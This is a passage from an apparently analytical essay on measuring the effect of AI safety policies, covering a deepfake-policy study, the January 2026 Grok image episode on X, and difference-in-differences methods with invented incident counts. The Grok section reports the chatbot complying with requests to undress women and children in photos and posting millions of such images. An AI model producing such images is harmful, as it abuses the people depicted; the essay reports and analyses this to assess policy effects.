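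Recorded incidents averaged 0.2 a month up to June 2020 and 0.3 a month afterwards. Only the adjusted measure fell, so the decline must come largely from a rise in the number of incidents that the regression predicted from the date, Google searches and GitHub stars. If TikTok's policy had stopped deepfakes from causing harm, one would hope to see fewer incidents, not just fewer than predicted.

The low p-value is weaker evidence than it looks. With three months on each side, a t-test can give 0.002 for a change of this size only if the months within each window are very similar, with a spread of no more than about 0.3 standard deviations. We would expect that similarity if the measure drifts slowly. But the t-test assumes the months are independent, so slow drift can produce a low p-value even without a sudden effect.

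The timing of the fall also makes its cause unclear. Abraham and colleagues ran an algorithm that looks for breaks in the series without using the dates of any policy. In their more detailed analysis, which divides the series into five segments, the fall starts in July 2020, the month before TikTok's update, and they label the low period "COVID-era suppression". Their main analysis, with three segments, has a break in the same month. An algorithm can easily misplace a break by a month in data this noisy, so the date does not rule out an effect of the policy. But the paper offers both the policy and the pandemic as explanations for the fall, and the data cannot be used to separate them.

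Anyone who accepts the TikTok result should also be ready to accept that Facebook's detection challenge, a contest to build software that spots deepfakes, made deepfakes worse, because the test is the same and the change is almost as large. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the contest may have encouraged people to discover new attacks. A more ordinary explanation is regression to the mean, this time upward, since risk in the preceding three months was unusually low, at −1.42, and then returned to normal.

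Facebook banned deepfakes on 6 January 2020, five weeks after the contest began. When Abraham and colleagues grouped the early laws and platform bans into one wave and used six-month windows, risk rose by 1.00 standard deviation (corrected p = 0.007). After a wave centred on platforms' labelling rules in March 2024, risk fell by 0.16 standard deviations, which was not significant. The evidence on platform policies is therefore mixed, with one fall, one rise and one result near zero.

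Abraham and colleagues rightly call their tests descriptive, because nobody assigned the policies at random and the windows may overlap with other events or longer trends. But their claim that TikTok's policy reduced risk is stronger than descriptive tests can support.

### The limits on Grok's image tool

A much stronger before-and-after case comes from January 2026. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, has an account on xAI's social network X. Users could reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. Many asked it to undress women, and some asked it to undress children.

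Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before 31 December 2025, when Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the nine days from 31 December to 8 January the account posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many.

X responded in two steps. It first restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues date this to 8 January, while *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, gives 9 January. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that by 9 January Grok was telling users on X that they needed a subscription. On 14 January X announced a technical block, for subscribers too, on editing images of real people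 to show them in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

The second step has no clear start date. Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2026) reported on the afternoon of 14 January that Grok was already said to be refusing deepfake requests. But Matthews (2026) wrote in The Washington Times that on the following day free users could still alter images through an edit button. An analyst using daily data would do best to leave out 8 to 15 January.

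The volume of images is a poor outcome for a before-and-after study. Conger and colleagues report that the first limit significantly reduced it, but a craze that began with one celebrity's post would probably have faded anyway, and a return to the daily average from before 31 December would be a 93% fall. Extending the trend would give an absurd baseline. If each nine-day period had run at its own average, a straight line through the 18 days would project more than 900,000 images a day by 17 January, and almost any real figure would make the policy look highly effective.

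The share of sexualised images is more useful. For the first AI Forensics report, *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January, without filtering for content. Google's Gemini model classified them, and a manual check of 100 images agreed with its proportions. People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, appeared in 53% of the images. AI Forensics found that this share was below 10% by 13–14 January.

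Part of this fall could come from a change in who was using the tool. Verified users made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If a smaller share of verified users' images had always shown minimal attire, the overall share would have dropped even if Grok's behaviour had not changed. This could explain the whole fall only if fewer than 10% of verified users' images showed minimal attire before the paywall, compared with at least 65% of everyone else's. A gap that wide is possible but seems unlikely, and AI Forensics could check it by splitting its December sample by type of account.

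The fading of the craze could explain the fall in volume more easily than the fall in the share. Six of the eight days in Bouchaud's sample came before Musk's post, and AI Forensics describes requests to undress people as growing throughout December. If the share was already near half before the surge, the end of the surge should have returned it to about half, not to under 10%. However, so many images appeared on 31 December and 1 January that those two days may have supplied most of the sample. A daily breakdown would show whether the share was already that high before the surge.

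Other events in the same fortnight may also have discouraged users from making requests. Musk warned on 3 January that people who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences, French and British authorities opened investigations, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. A better outcome measure would be Grok's refusal rate for undressing requests, because a drop in demand would not necessarily change it.

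### A later measurement that does not continue the series

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), a team at Delft University of Technology, measured the same problem later in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. They sampled public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and analysed 50,041 in which it had generated an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised image of a real person and received one. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. Excluding the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture lowers the share to 2.94%.

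The figures of 53%, under 10% and 3% can't be read as one downward trend, because the studies measured different things. AI Forensics counted images showing minimal attire, which includes a swimsuit in a picture that nobody objects to. The Delft team counted conversations that contained an explicit request about a real person and a result that complied with it. The studies also used different samples and classifiers. The last two figures could both be correct for the same day if about 10 images in 100 showed minimal attire and about 3 conversations in 100 met the narrower Delft definition.

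Such a share can vary widely depending on how it is defined. Conger and colleagues estimated that 41% of images at the height of the surge were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, included sexualised images of men and children as well and estimated 65%.

Fontana and colleagues say they cannot tell whether abuse rose or fell, because their whole study period came after both limits. They also cannot calculate the refusal rate, because they kept only conversations in which Grok produced an image. Comparing the two periods would require applying the same definition to both sets of images. The Delft team has put its prompts online, so this may be possible for any December images that still exist.

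Small changes in the rate may also be hard to interpret. In their data, nine users accounted for about a fifth of the confirmed cases, and the daily share ranged from low single digits to just above 6%. If X had suspended those nine accounts in the middle of the study, the rate could have fallen by about a fifth with no change to Grok.

### Why a sudden, large fall can persuade

Neither the Grok comparison nor the TikTok one has a control group, but the Grok comparison is far more convincing. The share fell by more than four-fifths within two weeks, so any rival explanation has to involve a very large and sudden change. Slow influences such as better models or changing tastes are unlikely to explain the drop. Changes in reporting also matter less, because the researchers classified Grok's output directly instead of relying on news coverage.

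A count of incidents would have missed nearly all of this. In the OECD's monitor, the entry *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* covers around 3 million images. A database with one such entry would show one incident in January whether X acted after nine days or ninety.

The policy could also affect the outcome directly, because X controlled the account that posted the images and could make it refuse requests. Cruise could similarly stop collisions by parking its cars. TikTok had no such control over deepfakes in the rest of the world.

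It is therefore reasonable to believe that X's measures caused much of the fall in the share. It is less clear how much came from the paywall and how much from the block. AI Forensics took its later sample on 13–14 January, mostly before X announced the block, although Grok may already have been refusing by then.

The definition may also overstate the fall in abuse. Conger and colleagues found that after the second limit Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and a classifier that looks for bikinis and underwear could miss some of those images. The limits covered only Grok on X. Its separate app and website went on producing sexual images, including more explicit ones, so the fall in public replies is the most anyone can claim for Grok as a whole.

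## Difference-in-differences between developers

Few safety policies will produce a fall as sudden as the one after X limited Grok. To judge a modest fall spread over a year, an analyst needs to compare it with the change over the same year at developers without the policy, as difference-in-differences does.

### The estimator and its assumptions

Call the period before the policy 1 and the period after it 2. The estimator needs four averages:

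effect = (treated₂ − treated₁) − (comparison₂ − comparison₁)

Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, state two assumptions that make this equal to the ATT. Parallel trends means that without the policy both groups would have changed by the same amount on average:

E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | treated] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | untreated]

No anticipation means that the policy had no effect before it began, so that Y₁(1) = Y₁(0) for the treated developer.

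The derivation takes two steps. Rearranging the parallel-trends equation gives the missing counterfactual:

E[Y₂(0) | treated] = E[Y₁(0) | treated] + E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | untreated]

The incident record contains everything on the right. With no anticipation, the first term is simply the treated developer's average before the policy, and the second is the change at developers that never had the policy. Subtracting this counterfactual from the treated developer's actual average in period 2 gives

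ATT = E[Y₂ − Y₁ | treated] − E[Y₂ − Y₁ | untreated]

Difference-in-differences still works if one developer has always had more incidents than the rest, because a constant gap between them cancels out. The parallel trends assumption is that this gap would have stayed the same without the policy. It fails if, for example, one developer's incident rate would have fallen after a spike through regression to the mean.

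Anticipation is a realistic worry with release gates. Suppose developer A in the invented example knew its gate was coming and rushed out a model beforehand, which raised its average for the earlier year from 10 incidents a month to 11. The estimate of prevented incidents would then be too high by one a month. If A had instead started testing early and brought the average down to 9, the estimate would be too low by one. Ending the baseline before anyone at A knew about the gate avoids both errors, but outsiders rarely know that date.

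### Two answers from the same four numbers

A went from 10 incidents a month to 12, and the comparison developers together went from 20 to 30. The estimated effect is

(12 − 10) − (30 − 20) = −8

incidents a month. This puts A's counterfactual at 20, so the rule appears to have cut incidents by 40%. The earlier comparison of growth rates, (12/10) / (30/20) = 0.8, puts the counterfactual at 15 and the cut at only 20%. Both calculations are difference-in-differences. One assumes that A would have added as many incidents as the others, and the other assumes that A would have grown by the same percentage.

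The first assumption is odd here, because the comparison figures are totals for several companies. If there were four equally sized companies, the average went from 5 incidents a month to 7.5. Using that average in place of the total gives an effect of 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 incidents a month, or 4% of a counterfactual of 12.5. The estimate in levels therefore depends on whether the analyst adds up or averages the comparison developers' incidents, but the ratio is 0.8 either way.

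Write a for A's earlier count and c₁ and c₂ for the comparison group's two counts. The two counterfactuals agree only if

a + (c₂ − c₁) = a × c₂/c₁

This requires either a = c₁, so that both started at the same level, or c₂ = c₁, so that nothing changed in the comparison group. In either case a single comparison would be enough, so the analyst would hardly need difference-in-differences.

Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, prove a much more general version of this. They show that parallel trends holds for every transformation of the outcome that keeps its order, such as logarithms or square roots, if and only if the whole distribution of untreated outcomes, and not just its average, shifts in parallel in the two groups. Essentially, this can happen in only three ways. The policy may be as good as randomly assigned, the distribution in each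 group may be stable over time, or the population may be a mixture of one part that fits the first description and one that fits the second.

Roth and Sant'Anna give an example of a mixture in which younger workers' earnings change over time but do not differ between the groups, while older workers' earnings differ between the groups but never change. Average earnings rise by 10.47 in both groups, although one starts at 22.65 and the other at 51.10, and average log earnings rise by 0.50 in both. There is no obvious reason why AI incidents would follow such a pattern. Roth and Sant'Anna also show that a mixture is impossible if outcomes are normally distributed in each group and period. The same is true of Poisson counts, the standard model for events that occur independently at a steady rate.

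Data can sometimes show that the choice of scale matters. Suppose the comparison developers' share of months without any incident fell from 50% to 10%, while A's share started at only 20%. A parallel shift would leave A with −20%, which is impossible, so parallel trends cannot hold on every scale. Roth and Sant'Anna turn this idea into a formal test and apply it to US minimum wages. For 2007 to 2015, the implied number of workers in some low-wage brackets is negative, and the test rejects the hypothesis that parallel trends hold on every scale (p < 0.001). For 2010 to 2015 it does not (p = 0.29), though they caution that passing the test does not show that the choice of scale is harmless.

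The analyst therefore has to justify the choice of scale. Ratios usually suit incident counts better, because they cancel changes, such as closer press coverage, that multiply every developer's count by the same factor. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, likewise doubt that outside influences would add equal amounts to two groups with very different starting averages. But proportional growth is still an assumption. If a new team of reporters looked for three stories about each company, every count would rise by about the same number, and levels would be the better choice.

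### Sparse counts and Poisson regression

Taking the logarithm of each month's count is the obvious way to work with ratios, but zero has no logarithm, and some months in the deepfake series have no incidents. Of the studies reviewed on this point in *Dealing with Logs and Zeros in Regression Models* (2022), 48% added a constant before taking logs, 35% used Poisson or similar regressions, and 31% dropped observations, with some studies using more than one of these methods.

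Dropping months with zero incidents before taking logs discards the months in which a safety policy worked best. Adding a constant to every count keeps those months, but the result depends heavily on the constant. Suppose a developer has 0, 0, 1 and 3 incidents in the four months before a policy and 0, 0, 0 and 2 in the four months after it. The monthly average falls by 50%. If the analyst adds 1 to each count and compares average logs, the estimated fall is 22%. Adding 0.01 instead makes it 71%.

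Chen and Roth prove that if a policy changes how often the outcome is zero, an analyst who uses log(1 + Y), or any other transformation that behaves like a logarithm for large values, can get an effect of any size by changing the units of Y. This matters for incident rates, which one analyst may state per thousand conversations and another per million. When they re-ran the analyses in ten published economics papers that used such a transformation, multiplying the outcome by 100 changed the estimated effect by more than 100% in five of them.

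Poisson regression avoids the problem because it models the logarithm of the average count, which can be above zero even when many months are not:

log E[N_it] = α_i + φ_t + β·D_it + log(exposure_it)

N_it is the number of incidents at developer i in month t. The term α_i absorbs lasting differences between developers, φ_t absorbs whatever changes every developer's count by the same factor in a month, and D_it is 1 for a developer with the policy in force and 0 otherwise. The last term, called an offset, has no coefficient to estimate. The estimated effect is e^β − 1, a percentage change in the average rate per use. The counts don't have to follow a Poisson distribution for β to be right on average in large samples, but the equation for the mean has to be right, and the analyst has to calculate the standard errors separately.

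With two groups, two periods and no offset, the regression gives the same result as the ratio calculation. Chen and Roth illustrate this with bribes paid on shipments between South Africa and Mozambique. After a tariff cut, the average bribe for affected products fell from 10,527 to 465 meticais, Mozambique's currency. For unaffected products it fell 75%, from 4,742 to 1,172. The same percentage fall would have taken the average for affected products to 2,602, and 465 is 82% below that. The original study used log(1 + Y) and found an effect of −3.7 with bribes measured in meticais. With bribes measured in thousands of dollars, the estimate is −0.11.

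In *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science*, Wang (2026) applied difference-in-differences to data much like incident counts. The study examined a change in who can submit to arXiv, a server for research papers. An institutional email address used to be enough for most new authors, but those without an earlier paper in the field now need an established author to vouch for them. The rule began in mathematics on 10 December 2025 and in all other fields on 21 January 2026. Wang counted first-time submitters in 143 subject categories over 94 weeks, with a median of four per category per week, and used total submissions as the offset. The main estimate is a 13.3% fall in the rate of newcomers.

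The choice of offset affects what this number means. Total submissions include those by newcomers, so a rule that keeps newcomers out also shrinks the denominator. Newcomers made up about 21% of submissions. If everyone else submitted as much as before, a 13.3% fall in the rate would correspond to a fall of about 16% in the number of newcomer submissions.

### Reading an event study

A single estimate of β hides when the effect appeared. An event study replaces it with a separate coefficient for each month before and after the policy:

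log E[N_it] = α_i + φ_t + Σ β_k·D_i·1[t − T = k] + log(exposure_it)

D_i marks the treated developer, T is the month the policy began, and k is the number of months since T. The sum leaves out k = −1, the last month before the policy, which serves as the baseline. Each β_k measures the gap between the treated developer's rate and the others' in month T + k, minus the same gap in the baseline month.

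The plot has k on the horizontal axis and the estimates on the vertical axis, with a bar showing the uncertainty of each estimate. Chen and Roth recommend plotting e^β − 1 so that the scale reads as a percentage. Before the policy date, the points should lie near zero if the developers were on parallel trends, and a slope suggests a pre-trend. After the policy date, the points show the effect over time, which would probably be a gradual decline for a release gate.

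The baseline month needs care because every other point is measured against it. If it was unusually bad, the whole plot shifts down, and the policy seems to have worked even before it began. Monthly estimates are also very noisy when incidents are rare. In the invented example, even under favourable assumptions, the 95% interval for a single month runs from about a third to three times the estimated ratio. Grouping the months into quarters narrows it to roughly half to double the estimate.

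*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* compares Change.org petitions in the United States, Britain and Canada with those in Australia, which received the platform's AI writing tool 11 weeks later. Its plot uses far more data, covering 65 weeks before the tool, with 237,020 petitions. Once the tool had fully launched, petitions in the three treated countries were 50 to 70 words longer than expected from the baseline. The researchers drew simultaneous bands, which allow for the number of weeks on the plot. With ordinary 95% intervals, about three of the 65 earlier weeks would have looked significantly different from zero by chance.

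Even so, the comparison depends mainly on Australia, which held a referendum on 14 October 2023, within those 11 weeks. Anything that changed only Australian petitions would appear, with the opposite sign, as an effect of the tool elsewhere. The researchers found consistent results when they added New Zealand and India as comparison countries. A study of an AI developer with only one close rival could not make this check.

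Some plots called event studies have no comparison group. Wang's includes only the non-mathematics categories, where the rule took effect on the same day, and the equation has no term for changes common to all categories. The flat line before January shows that newcomers' share had been steady, but not that these categories were moving in parallel with any others. The equation also adds 0.5 to each count before taking logs, the practice that Chen and Roth warn against.

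### When developers adopt at different dates

Developers rarely adopt a policy on the same day. The usual approach has been to put all of them into one two-way fixed-effects regression, so called because it has a term for each developer and a term for each month:

Y_it = α_i + φ_t + β·D_it + ε_it

Many researchers read β as an average effect of the policy, which is correct if the effect is the same for every developer and constant over time. Otherwise, β can even have the wrong sign.

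Suppose developers B and C would each have had 20 incidents a month for three years without a release gate. B adopts one at the start of the second year and C at the start of the third. The gate prevents 4 incidents a month in its first year and 16 in its second, as older models go out of use.

| Incidents per month (invented) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, gate from year 2 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
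| C, gate from year 3 | 20 | 20 | 16 |

The gate reduced incidents in every year it was in force, by an average of 8 a month, but the regression estimates an increase of 2 a month (β = +2).

The econometrician Andrew Goodman-Bacon worked out why, as Roth and colleagues explain. The coefficient is a weighted average of all the two-by-two comparisons in the data, and this example has two. Between years 1 and 2, B's count falls by 4 while C's stays the same, which correctly gives −4. Between years 2 and 3, C's count falls by 4 while B's falls by 12, because B's gate is still becoming more effective. The regression uses B as the comparison group for this period, which gives −4 − (−12) = +8. The average of −4 and +8 is +2.

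Econometricians call the second comparison "forbidden" because it uses a unit that already has the policy to show what would have happened without it. Event-study regressions have a similar weakness when effects differ between early and late adopters. The coefficients for the months before the policy can then differ from zero even if the trends were parallel, so the plot may show a pre-trend that never existed.

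Callaway and Sant'Anna proposed a remedy in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018). They estimate a separate effect for each group of units that adopted in the same period g, at each later time t:

ATT(g, t) = E[Y_t − Y_(g−1) | adopted at g] − E[Y_t − Y_(g−1) | not yet adopted at t]

The baseline is g − 1, the period just before adoption, and the comparison group contains only units that have not adopted the policy by time t. The analyst then averages the estimated effects with weights that suit the question, for example to find the mean effect in the first year after adoption.

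For B in year 2, this gives (16 − 20) − (20 − 20) = −4, which is correct. It gives no estimate for year 3, because every developer has a gate by then. More generally, *Estimating Treatment Effects Under Bounded Heterogeneity* (2025) states that once every unit has adopted, these estimators cannot recover the full average effect without further assumptions. If a third developer had stayed at 20 incidents a month without a gate, the method would recover all three effects, −4 and −16 for B and −4 for C.

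The arXiv study has this limitation. After 21 January every category had the new rule, so the only clean comparison is between mathematics and the other categories during the six weeks before that date. It gives a fall of 6.1%, less than half the main estimate of 13.3%. The main estimate comes from a two-way fixed-effects model that also uses mathematics as a comparison group after mathematics had adopted the rule. It could still be closer to the average effect, since other fields may have reacted more strongly, but it requires the additional assumption that the effect on mathematics had stopped changing.

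Other corrected estimators work on the same principle. According to de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's survey, *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), their own estimator gives the same first-period effect as Callaway and Sant'Anna's when units adopt a policy at different dates, never drop it, and serve as comparisons until they adopt it. Splitting the data so finely makes the estimates noisy. In *Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences*, Arora and Wagle (2026) propose a compromise that pools only the effects that appear equal. In their simulation, this reduced the variance of the estimates by 26% to 52%, provided the effects that did differ were far enough apart to distinguish.

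Each adoption date may apply to only one AI developer, so every ATT(g, t) would be estimated from only one treated company. Fewer companies also remain for comparison as a safety practice spreads, and those that adopt it last may differ most from the early adopters.

### How large an effect the data could show

So far the four averages have been exact. In reality chance affects each of them, and with few incidents it affects them a lot. The most favourable case is that incidents are independent Poisson events. The variance of the log of a count is then about one divided by the count. Over a full year, A had 120 incidents before the rule and 144 after it, and the comparison developers had 240 and 360. The standard error of the log ratio is

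√(1/120 + 1/144 + 1/240 + 1/360) = 0.149

The log of 0.8 is −0.223, so the 95% interval runs from −0.515 to 0.069, or from 0.60 to 1.07 as a ratio. The data are compatible with anything from a 40% reduction in incidents to a 7% increase.

In levels, the same counts give a standard error of 2.4 incidents a month, and the effect of −8 has a 95% interval from −12.8 to −3.2. The choice of scale therefore determines both the size of the effect and whether it is statistically significant. An analyst who tried both scales and reported only the levels would have a strong-looking finding that depends entirely on the assumption that, without the policy, A would have gained as many incidents as all its competitors combined.

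A study should also have a good chance of detecting an effect if there is one. By convention, that means 80% power at the 5% level, which requires a true effect about 2.8 standard errors from zero. Here 2.8 × 0.149 = 0.417, and e^(−0.417) = 0.66, so the rule would have to reduce incidents by at least about 34%. Preventing a fifth of A's incidents would be a considerable achievement, but more often than not the result would not be statistically significant. The study would need about three and a half times as many incidents to detect a reduction of that size with 80% power.

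Adding comparison developers helps only a little. Even if their counts were large enough to add no noise, A's own 120 and 144 incidents would leave a standard error of 0.124, making the smallest detectable reduction 29%. Public databases often have far fewer incidents. Abraham and colleagues found 0.62 incidents a month for self-driving cars across the whole industry. At that rate, a study with a year of data on each side of the policy could detect only a reduction of roughly 77% or more, even with a perfect comparison group.

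Real incidents are also not independent, since a single faulty model or newspaper investigation can add dozens of reports. If the variance of the counts is twice their mean, the standard error rises to 0.21, the interval widens to between 0.53 and 1.21, and the smallest detectable reduction grows to 45%.

Serial correlation, in which a bad month tends to follow a bad month, adds further uncertainty. If the correlation between neighbouring months is 0.5 and fades steadily, a yearly average is about 1.6 times as uncertain as it would be with independent months. *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?* (Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan, 2004) made this problem famous by assigning invented laws to random US states and years and testing for effects on women's wages. With conventional standard errors, up to 45% of these laws appeared to have a significant effect at the 5%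 level.

### Only one treated developer

The standard way to handle serial correlation is to cluster the standard errors by unit, here the developer, which allows for any pattern of correlation within each developer's series. But Roth and colleagues note that this requires many treated and many untreated units. A study of one company's release gate has only one treated unit.

Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich's survey *Inference with few treated units* (2025, revised May 2026) shows how badly clustering fails when only one unit is treated. The regression picks the effect that fits the treated unit's change exactly, which leaves that unit with no residual. The clustering formula therefore counts none of that unit's random variation, only the noise in the comparison group. In the survey's simulation, the policy had no effect, and there were 100 comparison units with the same normally distributed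 noise as the treated ones. A test at the 5% level should have found an effect in 5% of runs.

| Treated units | True variance relative to the average estimated variance | Share of runs with a false "effect" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 84% |
| 2 | 2.9 | 35% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 22% |
| 4 | 1.4 | 16% |
| 5 | 1.3 | 15% |

Alvarez and colleagues advise researchers with one treated unit not to report clustered standard errors at all.

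Conley and Taber addressed this problem in 2011 by using the comparison units to estimate how much a unit's count changes for reasons unrelated to the policy. The analyst calculates each comparison developer's change, subtracts the group's average change, and checks how many of the remaining deviations are at least as large as the estimated effect. If few are, chance is an unlikely explanation. Because the method uses one before-and-after change per developer, the deviations already reflect any serial correlation in the counts.

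Suppose the comparison group in the invented example is four developers that each had 5 incidents a month in the first year, and 6, 7, 8 and 9 in the second. The totals are still 20 and 30, but the first developer's incidents rose by 20%, the same as A's, without a release gate. The slow rise in A's incidents therefore no longer looks unusual, which can't be seen from the totals alone.

The method may need more comparison developers than the AI industry has. In the version that Alvarez and colleagues recommend, which is closely related to the permutation tests used with synthetic control, the p-value with N comparison units cannot be below 1/(N + 1). Significance at the 5% level is therefore impossible with fewer than 19 comparison units, and the survey gives 20 as the practical minimum. Few safety policies will have 20 developers comparable to the one that adopted them.

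Conley and Taber's basic method also assumes that the treated developer's count is as noisy as the other developers' counts. But developers vary widely in size, and small counts fluctuate more in percentage terms. With Poisson counts, the log change has a standard error of 0.12 for a developer that goes from 120 incidents a year to 144, and 0.39 for one that goes from 12 to 14. If the treated developer is small and its competitors are large, ordinary fluctuations will look like policy effects too often. If it is large and they are small, the method will miss real effects. Ferman and Pinto's 2019 correction estimates how the noise depends on size and rescales the comparison developers' deviations to match. It needs many comparison developers to estimate that relationship well.

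The analyst can also use the treated developer's own past, checking whether its gap from the comparison group after the policy is unusual compared with the gaps in earlier months. This works with few comparison developers and allows noise levels to differ between developers. But it requires a long record in which the size and pattern of the fluctuations stay the same, and few AI products have existed unchanged for long enough. If several developers adopted the policy, the analyst can use methods that rely on symmetric errors, but these need at least six treated developers to reach significance at the 5% level.

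Each method rests on different assumptions, so Alvarez and colleagues suggest reporting the p-values from every method whose assumptions are plausible in the case at hand. Using the largest p-value is a cautious approach that is valid as long as at least one of the methods is, though it can make a real effect harder to detect.

The arXiv study shows how easy this problem is to miss. Wang reports p = 0.0006 for the 6.1% fall in mathematics, with standard errors clustered by the eight broad fields in which arXiv administers the rule. Only mathematics had the new rule at the time. With seven comparison fields, the method that Alvarez and colleagues recommend could not give a p-value below 0.125, however large the effect. Wang reports that a bootstrap, a method based on resampling, also supports the main conclusions, but this type of bootstrap has known weaknesses when few clusters are treated.

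Anything else that affected mathematicians that December could have affected all 30 categories of mathematics, so splitting the field into those categories would not produce 30 independent experiments. The same is true of a developer's models, which share staff, training methods, users and press attention. Counting ten models under one release gate as ten treated units would make the result look far more certain than it is.

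## Trends that already differed before the policy

For the invented developer A, difference-in-differences estimated that the release gate reduced incidents by 20%. That estimate assumes that A's count would have grown by half without the gate, as the comparison developers' did. But A's incidents may already have been falling relative to theirs before the gate was adopted. If so, this pre-trend would probably have continued without the gate, and the estimate would wrongly include it in the gate's effect. Even a small pre-trend would be enough to account for the whole 20%.

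### How a small drift becomes an effect

Write g_t for the logarithm of A's incident rate in month t minus the logarithm of the comparison group's. Suppose the policy does nothing and this gap drifts by a steady amount d each month:

g_t = g_0 + d·t

The average gap is g_0 + 6.5d over months 1 to 12, before the policy, and g_0 + 18.5d over months 13 to 24, after it. Difference-in-differences subtracts the first from the second:

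bias = (g_0 + 18.5d) − (g_0 + 6.5d) = 12d

With m months before the policy and n months after it, the bias is d·(m + n)/2, which is the drift d multiplied by the distance between the midpoints of the two periods.

The logarithm of A's ratio of 0.8 is −0.223. Setting 12d = −0.223 gives d = −0.0186, a relative decline of about 1.8% a month. For a developer with 10 incidents a month, that is about a fifth of an incident, too small to notice from one month to the next.

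Longer windows make the problem worse. With two years on each side, the same drift produces a false reduction of 36%, and the standard error falls from 0.149 to about 0.105. The false effect grows from 1.5 standard errors to more than 4, so the longer study would almost certainly produce a statistically significant result.

An event study compares each month with the last month before the policy, which is closer in time to the outcomes. This lowers the average bias over the following year to only 6.5d, or a false reduction of 11%. But A's baseline is now about 10 incidents, so the standard error of the average effect rises to 0.40.

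### Adopting a policy after a bad run

Labour economists met this problem in studies of job training. *Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices* (2022) recounts Orley Ashenfelter's 1978 finding that people who entered training programmes had typically suffered a fall in earnings the year before. Zhang (2026), in *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity*, explains how this "Ashenfelter's dip" can make difference-in-differences overstate the benefit of training. If the fall was temporary, participants' earnings would have recovered without any training. People who did not enrol were, on average, having a slightly good year, so their earnings would have slipped back.

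With AI incidents the picture is upside down, but the bias still favours the policy. Suppose every developer averages 10 incidents a month and A adopts a release gate after a month with 16. The comparison developers averaged 9 in that month, partly because a developer with a worse month might have adopted a gate too. If everyone has 10 the next month, the estimate is

(10 − 16) − (10 − 9) = −7

incidents a month, with no policy effect at all. Six of the seven come from regression to the mean at A, and the seventh comes from the comparison group.

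Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, work out which reasons for adopting a policy are compatible with parallel trends. Let ω stand for everything a developer takes into account when it decides. Parallel trends holds for every possible decision rule based on ω if and only if

E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | ω] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0)]

Nothing in ω may predict how the developer's incidents would have changed without the policy. How strict this condition is depends on what ω contains. If developers decide only on lasting traits, such as cautious management, those traits must not predict the change. If they also look at recent incidents, any departure from the average must be expected to persist in full (the martingale property). If the analyst is unwilling to rule out anything, including foresight, incidents without the policy must change by the same amount for every developer.

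Incident counts are unlikely to have the martingale property. Abraham and colleagues fitted a forecasting model to self-driving incidents, in which only about 5% of an unexpected rise carried over into later months. Ghanem and colleagues show that in a simple linear version, the bias from this source is the share of the gap between the groups that persists, minus one, multiplied by the size of that gap before the policy. If A had 6 more incidents than a normally similar developer before the policy and 5% of that gap persisted, the bias would be (0.05 − 1) × 6 = −5.7 incidents a month.

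It therefore helps to choose comparison developers whose recent incident rates were close to A's. Ghanem and colleagues tested a similar idea on a US training programme whose effect was known from a randomised trial. Adjusting for participants' characteristics narrowed the initial gap between the groups and reduced the bias.

However, Zhang shows that matching on the last month alone may fail when the decision depends on both lasting traits and recent outcomes. If A normally has 10 incidents a month and has just had 16, its closest match may be a developer that always has 16. If A returns to 10 the next month while its match stays at 16, the study would wrongly attribute the difference of 6 to the policy. Zhang's remedy uses long records to match units on both long-run and recent outcomes, but it needs far more units than there are AI developers.

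The direction of the bias also depends on how outcomes behave over time. Zhang re-examined US family planning programmes, which tended to reach counties with high birth rates. Correcting for this selection produced a larger estimated fall in births than difference-in-differences had.

### Anticipation, growth, releases and press attention

Developers who anticipate a policy can also create a gap before its official start date, but this gap is an effect of the policy. As with A's release gate earlier, the estimate understates the benefit if developers test more strictly before the start date and overstates it if they rush out models. Anticipation is especially likely with laws because legislatures usually pass them well before they take effect.

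Anticipation of a policy and an unrelated drift can look the same on a plot. Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025) point out in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence* that when groups diverge steadily with no break at the policy date, the policy's effect may have begun early and grown slowly, or the groups may have been diverging for other reasons. Distinguishing the two requires knowledge from outside the data.

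A more ordinary cause is that companies' use grows at different rates. Suppose A's use grows by 3% a month, its competitors' use grows by 5%, and no company's systems become safer. A's incident count then falls by 1.9% a month relative to theirs, and a study comparing the year before the policy with the year after finds a false reduction of 21%. If A grows faster than its competitors, the bias goes the other way and can hide the effect of a policy that worked. Dividing incident counts by exposure removes this bias only if the usage figures are accurate. An error of two percentage points in A's estimated monthly growth produces a bias about as large as the original.

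New models complicate matters because they do not produce a smooth trend. If a release brings a burst of incidents that fades as the developer fixes faults, the bias depends on the calendar:

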